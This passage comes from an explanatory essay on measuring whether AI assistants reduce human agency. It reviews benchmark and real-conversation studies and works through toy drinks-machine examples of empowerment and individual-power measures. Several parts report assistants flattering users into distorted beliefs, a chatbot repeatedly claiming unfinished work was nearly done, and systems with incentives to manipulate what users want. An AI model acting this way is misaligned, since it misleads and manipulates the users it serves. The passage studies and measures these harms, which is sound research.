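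The test of value manipulation covers less than its name suggests. An assistant loses points if it steers a user who values palindromes towards money instead. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values like this one so that political or moral caution wouldn't affect the replies. But an assistant could respect a stranger's values in one message and still change what a regular user wants over a year, which the test wouldn't detect. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target, which seems right given these gaps.

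### Newer models under pressure

Sturgeon and colleagues haven't published scores for any model from 2026, but other researchers have tested newer models on related behaviours. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in conversations of up to six turns. A language model again plays the user, but this time it keeps pressing the assistant. For example, a learner who can't choose between a design course and a programming course asks the assistant to choose, then mentions two messages later that enrolment is about to close. The assistant passes if it invites the learner to weigh the courses by their own interests.

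On the measures grouped under "Agency & Purpose", the models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0 per cent of conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 43.9 per cent. They did worse on learning, at 45.9 and 16.3 per cent respectively. They supported independent reasoning less often when the simulated user was a teenager.

These figures come from a stress test, so they don't show how often assistants behave badly in ordinary use. Reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71 per cent of the conversations they sampled. The grading is also imperfect. When the grading model assessed the same conversations three times, all three verdicts matched in 82.5 per cent of them. Because the tests differ, comparing HumanAgencyBench and ImpactBench scores can't show whether assistants have improved.

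A narrower test suggests that progress has been uneven. *DelusionEval* (2026) covers chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, including attributing grand significance. Lower scores are better. For this behaviour, GPT-4o scored 45.1 and the newer GPT-5.4, on its high setting, scored 4.9, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3 and Grok 4.20 scored 49.1.

### Searching real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, examines interactions between assistants and real users. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is empowered in this sense, although he would score very low on empowerment measured in bits.

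A conversation rarely shows what someone's deeper values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion.** The assistant could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person.
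- **Action distortion.** The user leaves value-laden choices to the assistant, or has it write their side of a personal relationship.

The sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and another rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

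Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

The overall rate combines topics with very different rates. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software. Software made up around 40 per cent of use, and a company could lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers, so a regulator should ask for the rates by topic.

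Sometimes the conversation showed that the harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values. Several had sent partners or relatives messages written by the assistant, then come back with regrets such as "it wasn't me". They could have chosen not to send the messages, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final say over whether to use something an AI has made doesn't by itself give a person control over what it does. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to tell an assistant that they regret taking its advice.

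In most of the worrying conversations, users had asked for the responses they received. Reality distortion most often came from flattering agreement, and outright invention was rare. A user would ask the assistant to confirm a suspicion, the assistant would confirm it, and the user would then form a larger suspicion based on it.

### Users liked the conversations that might harm them

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions than to the average conversation.

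Ratings stayed above average even when users had adopted a false belief, but were well below average when users had acted or judged against their own values. People may notice when they have gone against their values but not when they have been misled. The method also explains part of the pattern, because the researchers identified the second group partly by expressions of regret.

A developer who trained an assistant on raw ratings might therefore make these conversations more common. Developers often train on a *preference model* instead, which predicts which replies people would prefer. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. So this preference model didn't make the problem much worse,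 but it did little to reduce it.

The exact rates may not be reliable. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the grading model's verdicts were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The difference between relationships and software is too large for grading errors to explain easily. The rise between late 2024 and late 2025 is harder to interpret, because the assistant may have changed or different people may have started leaving ratings.

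### Asking people how much control they feel

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Between April and July 2025, participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. Some had a further interview with a friend or relative, which could reveal differences between what participants said and what others had noticed.

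Most participants felt that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. Beacock and colleagues sorted the gains into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and dealing with institutions. Gains in dealing with institutions were the least common. One father felt better able to judge the clinicians treating his autistic son, but participants generally didn't feel any more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself.

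These feelings persisted even after serious failures. A business owner, identified as Rhonda, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that perceived gains in agency often influence how people use AI more than errors do. But they recruited people who used chatbots every day, so anyone who had given up after a failure like Rhonda's wouldn't have been in the sample. The finding is therefore better evidence of why committed users stay than of how people in general react.

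Participants with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. A man who had always felt in charge of his life reported none, although he used AI often. In *Who's in Charge?*, signs of distortion were more common among users in distress or isolation. The two studies cover different people and define their terms differently, but the users who feel most helped by AI may overlap with those it is most likely to mislead.

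Many participants had doubts of their own. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or weaken abilities people will need later.

### Why felt control can differ from actual control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects the *sense of agency*. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* reviews the main theories. According to the comparator theory, the brain predicts what a movement will do and compares the prediction with what the senses detect. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the result. The theory of apparent mental causation describes a similar but conscious comparison between what a person intended and what happened.

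Both comparisons begin once the intention exists, so they help a person notice when someone else has moved their arm, but not when someone else has changed their mind. Suppose a shopping assistant spends weeks praising one brand of running shoe to a man who had no preference. He comes to want that brand, orders a pair and receives it. He feels in control because the result matches his intention, and he did cause the purchase, but he can't tell from that feeling where the intention came from.

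The feeling of control can also be wrong about simpler things. Some experiments suggest that people feel in control while still choosing an action, before they have seen any result. Mitelut and colleagues cite one in which cues shown too briefly to notice affected how much control participants felt. The researchers fear that advanced AI could learn to exploit such weaknesses, reducing people's influence while leaving their feeling of control intact.

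The experiments show that this is possible but not that it is common. Many of them concern movements lasting about a second, whereas Beacock and colleagues asked about a general sense of capability built up over months. To find out how often users are mistaken, researchers would need to measure users' confidence and their actual ability in the same people. They could ask Oberman's driver how confident she is of finding her way across town, then switch off the app and see whether she arrives.

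### The same decision under each method

Suppose a woman describes her boyfriend to an assistant and asks whether to leave him. The assistant calls him manipulative and tells her to leave. She does, and feels more in control of her life than she has in years.

HumanAgencyBench would deduct points for the advice because the assistant made an important decision for her. The graders in *Who's in Charge?* would probably find potential for value judgement distortion, but no actual harm unless she came back and expressed regret. Beacock and colleagues would record a gain in agency; one of their participants credited AI with helping her leave an unfaithful boyfriend.

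These verdicts are compatible because one method observes the assistant's conduct, another the exchange, and the third the user's feeling. None of them shows whether the decision was hers. She may have known for a year that she wanted to leave and needed only encouragement, or she may have had doubts that the assistant talked her out of. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know what she wanted before the conversation and what she thinks months later.

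The methods also treat lost skills differently. A test of whether assistants encourage learning is meant to protect skills. *Who's in Charge?* counts a lost skill only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Its example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS. By that standard, Oberman's driver may have lost nothing that counts, although she would be stranded if the app failed.

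### From conversation records to bits

None of these scores estimates empowerment or individual power, but Sturgeon and colleagues did use empowerment when choosing their six behaviours. They rated its relevance to each behaviour from 0 to 10, giving encouraging learning a 10 and avoiding value manipulation a 0. The ratings are subjective, but the zero makes sense because changing what someone wants needn't change what they can do.

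Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using a product's records to calculate a minimum for goal revelation, which they call the *satisfaction floor*. This is the closest link to a formal measure so far. A company could calculate it every month to check whether users still get what they came for.

Suppose a travel assistant books beach trips, city trips, mountain trips and family visits. In January, users want each kind equally often, and the assistant books the right kind 70 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Over the year it recommends the beach to everyone. By December, 97 per cent of users want the beach, and the assistant has stopped booking anything else.

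| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Users who get the trip they want (p) | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Listed goals met by an average booking (q) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Satisfaction floor, using all sessions together | 0.64 bits | 1.76 bits |
| Satisfaction floor, giving each goal equal weight | 0.64 bits | 0 bits |

The floor nearly triples when it is calculated from all the sessions together. Yet a December booking can't be used to tell what the user wanted, because every user gets the beach. The calculation is wrong because the proof assumes that all goals are equally likely, which was true in January but not in December.

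An auditor can correct this by calculating the success rate for each goal separately and then averaging the four rates. In December the rate is 1 for the beach and 0 for every other goal, so p is 0.25, the same as q, and the floor is zero. The correction works only if enough users still want something other than the beach, such as a city break, for the records to show that they can't get it.

The auditor also has to decide when to record the goal. If a user arrives wanting the mountains and the assistant talks them into the beach, the session is a failure when scored against their first request but a success when scored against their last. Asking for the goal before the assistant says anything would detect persuasion within a session, but would miss earlier influence, as when a user arrives in December already wanting the beach because of what the assistant recommended in June. To detect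 that, the company would need a comparison group, such as customers it had randomly assigned to a version that recommends nothing.

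## Checking a borrowed measure, with one case worked through

The travel company's satisfaction floor rose because one of its assumptions was no longer true, and borrowed measures can mislead in similar ways. Five questions catch many of these mistakes, and most can be answered with only pen and paper.

### 1. Is a high score good, bad or neutral for the new subject?

A quick way to test a borrowed measure is to look for two people who would both score highly but whose situations we would judge very differently. The honest building inspector and the gambling addict are such a pair for MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. If such a pair is easy to find, a high score doesn't indicate whether a person's situation is good or bad, and an evaluator needs a second measure to distinguish the two cases.

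Consistency of choice is another neutral score. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions of 60 comparisons, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard.

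Participants who gave weight to more factors were less consistent. Some people's answers changed because they considered fewer factors as the sessions went on. A very consistent participant may therefore have thought the problem through, or may have stopped considering some of the factors. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone don't show how or why someone's moral preferences changed.

### 2. Does the score change if we relabel the person's goals?

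One way to test a borrowed measure is to shuffle which outcome belongs to which goal, leave the rest of the situation unchanged, and recalculate the score. If the score stays the same, the measure can't show whether people get what they want.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that Siddharth Reddy and colleagues encountered this problem in 2022. Randomly reassigning an interface's keys doesn't change how much information passes from a user's commands to the next state. Reddy's team added a reward for commands that depend closely on the situation, assuming that people give more erratic commands when an interface is confusing. Measuring capability doesn't require this assumption, because capability falls as soon as people stop getting what they pursue.

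The shuffle should move every goal. Suppose a machine serves tea, coffee and hot chocolate, and a customer can be sure of getting whichever she wants. Her individual power is the base-2 logarithm of what she could attain, added up across all the goals on a list. Here it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Swapping only tea and coffee leaves her with one attainable goal and 0 bits. Moving all three leaves her with none, so her power is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

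### 3. Whose goals count, and from what time?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers to this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If each moment is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, the gains from influencing him outweigh the initial loss by the third theory.

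Using only his original preferences would avoid this, but it fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet, and it keeps encouraging him even though he hates being one, because his original preferences still determine the score.

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight answers either allow undesirable influence or are so cautious that an AI could do very little. An evaluator should therefore calculate the score using at least two sets of goals, such as those a person had before using the product and those they have now. If the results differ, the person's goals have probably changed, and the evaluator should find out why.

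### 4. Does the score assume a model of the person that may be wrong?

Individual power relies on a model of how people would pursue their goals, and empowerment assumes they could use any pattern of actions, however complicated. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, the user and the bystander never changed how they responded to the assistant, but a real bystander who kept finding boxes in the way might complain or take another route.

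A model can also make its own predictions come true, a problem that *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* raises for any AI that acts on its predictions. For example, a machine that predicts a customer will want coffee might heat the coffee before she orders. She then orders coffee to save time, and the model looks accurate.

The remedy is to calculate the score again with another plausible model and publish both results. If they differ greatly, the score depends more on the modeller's assumptions than on the person.

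### 5. Does raising the score for one party lower it for another?

Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which an assistant is certain to reduce a bystander's empowerment. They call an action a trade-off if, compared with a reference assistant, it increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's. Suppose an assistant makes ten more trade-offs than the reference assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, for a total of at least 2 bits. If the assistant's other actions restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander must lose empowerment overall.

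Adding the two parties' scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a woman and a man share a machine that brews one pot at a time, and each wants tea half the time and coffee half the time, independently of the other. If only her button counts, she has 1 bit of empowerment and he has none. If the machine secretly tosses a coin to decide whose button counts, each of them gets the drink they chose 75 per cent of the time. Each then has 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits, so the total falls from 1 bit to 0.38.

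An assistant that maximised the total would therefore let the woman decide every time. But the coin toss produces just as many wanted drinks overall. With the coin toss, each person gets the right drink 75 per cent of the time, whereas letting her decide gives her 100 per cent and him 50. An evaluator should look at each party's score before adding the scores together.

### Four drinks machines

A simpler machine, with one customer, shows how the measures can disagree. A woman wants tea or coffee equally often, and presses the button for the drink she wants. There are four versions of the machine:

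- **A** serves the drink on the button.
- **B** swaps the drinks, so the tea button gives coffee and the coffee button gives tea.
- **C** serves the drink on the button, but first persuades her always to want coffee.
- **D** serves coffee whichever button she presses.

She presses once per visit. There is no discounting for delay, and she doesn't know about the swap in B. The only goals on the list are "get tea" and "get coffee", and she has attained neither before she presses. For C, the first three scores are calculated starting after the persuasion.

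Her empowerment in A is 1 bit. If she pressed each button half the time, there would be 1 bit of uncertainty about the drink, and knowing which button she pressed would remove all of it, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. It is also 1 bit in B, because the press determines the drink there too. In C she never presses "tea", but empowerment depends on what she could do, so it is still 1 bit. In D the drink never varies, so her empowerment is 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

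To calculate MEG for the goal of getting the drink she wants, we assign a utility of 1 to the wanted drink and 0 to the other, and use base-2 logarithms so that the result is in bits. In A she always gets what she wants, and the only policy that achieves this is to press the matching button every time. That policy predicts each press with probability 1, while a random guess has probability ½, so MEG is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. In B she never gets what she wants. Only the same policy fails every time, so MEG is again 1 bit, though signed MEG would be −1. In C she wants coffee, presses "coffee" and gets it, so MEG is also 1 bit. In D every policy succeeds half the time, so the goal predicts her presses no better than a random guess and MEG is 0.

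In A, she would get tea if she pursued tea and coffee if she pursued coffee, so both capabilities are 1 and her individual power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. In B, both capabilities are 0, so her power is log₂ 0, or minus infinity. In C, her power is 1 bit again, because the tea button would still work if she wanted tea. In D, she can get only coffee, so her power is log₂(0 + 1) = 0 bits. The exponent in the formula makes no difference here, because every capability is either 0 or 1.

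**Success by her original wants** is the share of visits on which she gets the drink she would have wanted before any persuasion. It is 1 in A and 0 in B. It is 0.5 in C and D, because she always gets coffee and would originally have wanted it half the time.

| Machine | Empowerment | MEG for the wanted drink | Individual power | Success by original wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: works | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
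| B: swaps the drinks | 1 bit | 1 bit | −∞ | 0 |
| C: persuades her, then works | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| D: always serves coffee | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 |

No single measure separates all four machines. Empowerment and MEG separate only D from the rest. Individual power also shows the swap, but the persuading machine gets full marks on it. Success by original wants is the same whether the machine persuades her or ignores her. Individual power and success by original wants together separate all four.

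### How much depends on the assumptions

The woman's individual power in B is minus infinity only because she doesn't know about the swap. Suppose she has a 50 per cent chance of realising it before she presses a button, and presses the other one if she does. Her capability for each drink is then 0.5 and, with the usual exponent of 2, her individual power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. Her individual power rises to 0.70 bits if the chance is 90 per cent and to 1 bit, the same as in A, if she is certain to know, while her empowerment is 1 bit throughout.

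The scores also depend on the list of goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* rules out negative individual power by requiring every state to count as attaining at least one goal. The state before she presses would then need a goal, such as "have no drink yet", which she has already attained. This adds 1 to the sum for every machine, so the scores become 1.58 bits for A and C, 0 for B and 1 for D. The ranking is the same, but the machine with the swapped drinks now scores 0, which was previously the score of the machine that serves only coffee.

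The score for C depends on when the calculation starts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold a person's goal fixed within each period they score, so any persuasion has to come before the period begins. Suppose a modeller starts the period earlier and includes the woman's tendency to give in. If she arrived wanting tea, she would still press "coffee", so her capability for tea would be 0. Her individual power would then be 0 bits, as in D. Individual power can therefore detect persuasion, but only if the modeller has already predicted that it will work.

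### When she learns to like coffee

Now suppose the woman uses machine A, which never tries to persuade her. One day a friend gives her a much better coffee than any she has had, and from then on she always wants coffee. Both buttons still work, so her empowerment and individual power are each 1 bit. She presses "coffee" and gets it, so MEG is 1 bit. Judged by her original wants, she succeeds half the time. All four scores match those of the persuading machine, so we can't use any of them to distinguish persuasion from learning.

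Carroll and colleagues found the same with Bob. When they kept the mathematics and changed the story, the influence could seem desirable. They conclude that the formal structure alone is sometimes not enough to identify the right objective.

In this case, it helps to compare the outcome with what each woman would have wanted without the machine's influence. The woman at machine C would still have wanted tea half the time, so she succeeds on 50 per cent of visits. The woman whose friend gave her the coffee would have changed anyway, so she succeeds on 100 per cent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of baseline to limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Where researchers can't observe the preferences, they can compare the choices people make in a fixed situation.

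But the baseline shows only who caused the change. If machine A had given her the good coffee as a free sample, the two cases would match again. Carroll and colleagues also suggest a rule that permits influence only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as if the AI had done nothing. Her original self would get the right drink on only half of her visits after the sample, so the rule would forbid both the free sample and the persuasion.

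### What a coherence test adds

Before the persuasion, if the woman were offered tea or coffee on many different days, she would choose each about half the time. Keswani and colleagues measure stability by how often a person gives their more common answer, so her stability would be 0.5, the lowest possible. After the persuasion it would be 1, the highest possible, and a coherence test would count the change as an improvement.

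*Effective empowerment*, which counts the influence people actually use, would instead fall from 1 bit to 0, because she no longer varies what she presses. Neither score shows whether the change was good for her, but an auditor can tell from a sudden move in either one that her choices have narrowed. Together, effective empowerment and individual power would distinguish all four machines, even without a record of what she originally wanted.

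However, a woman who had drunk only coffee all her life would get the same scores at machine A as the persuaded woman gets at machine C. The auditor therefore needs records from before the change. She also needs to know what else affected the choices. If the persuaded woman used to want coffee when she had slept badly and tea when she hadn't, her earlier choices were consistent, and they scored as unstable only because the test left out her sleep.

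### What an influence diagram adds

A causal influence diagram can show whether the machine would gain by changing what she wants. Suppose the designers reward machine C whenever she gets the drink she currently wants, but the tea has run out 20 per cent of the times she wants it. If the machine leaves her preferences alone, its average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it persuades her always to want coffee, its average reward is 1.

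In the diagram, a path runs from the machine's decision to persuade her, through her wants, to its reward. By the test Everitt and colleagues proposed, the machine may therefore have an incentive to change her wants. In this case it does, because if it made its case but her wants stayed the same, its reward would be 0.9 instead of 1. No such path exists when the change comes from a friend's coffee, because the machine's decision has no effect on her wants.

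The designers could instead reward the machine for serving what she originally wanted. Persuading her would then lower its average reward from 0.9 to 0.5, and the best way to raise the reward would be to order more tea.

The diagram is less useful for finding the swapped drinks. In both A and B, an arrow runs from her press to the drink, and you need the numbers to see that B gives her the wrong one. The diagram also can't distinguish the persuasion from a free sample offered to sell more coffee, since the machine influences her wants and gains from it in both cases.

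An auditor must examine how the machine changed her mind to separate those two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. A free sample doesn't do that, because it gives the woman evidence she can judge for herself. If the machine falsely told her the tea was stale, it manipulated her, and the auditor would find the false claim in its messages.
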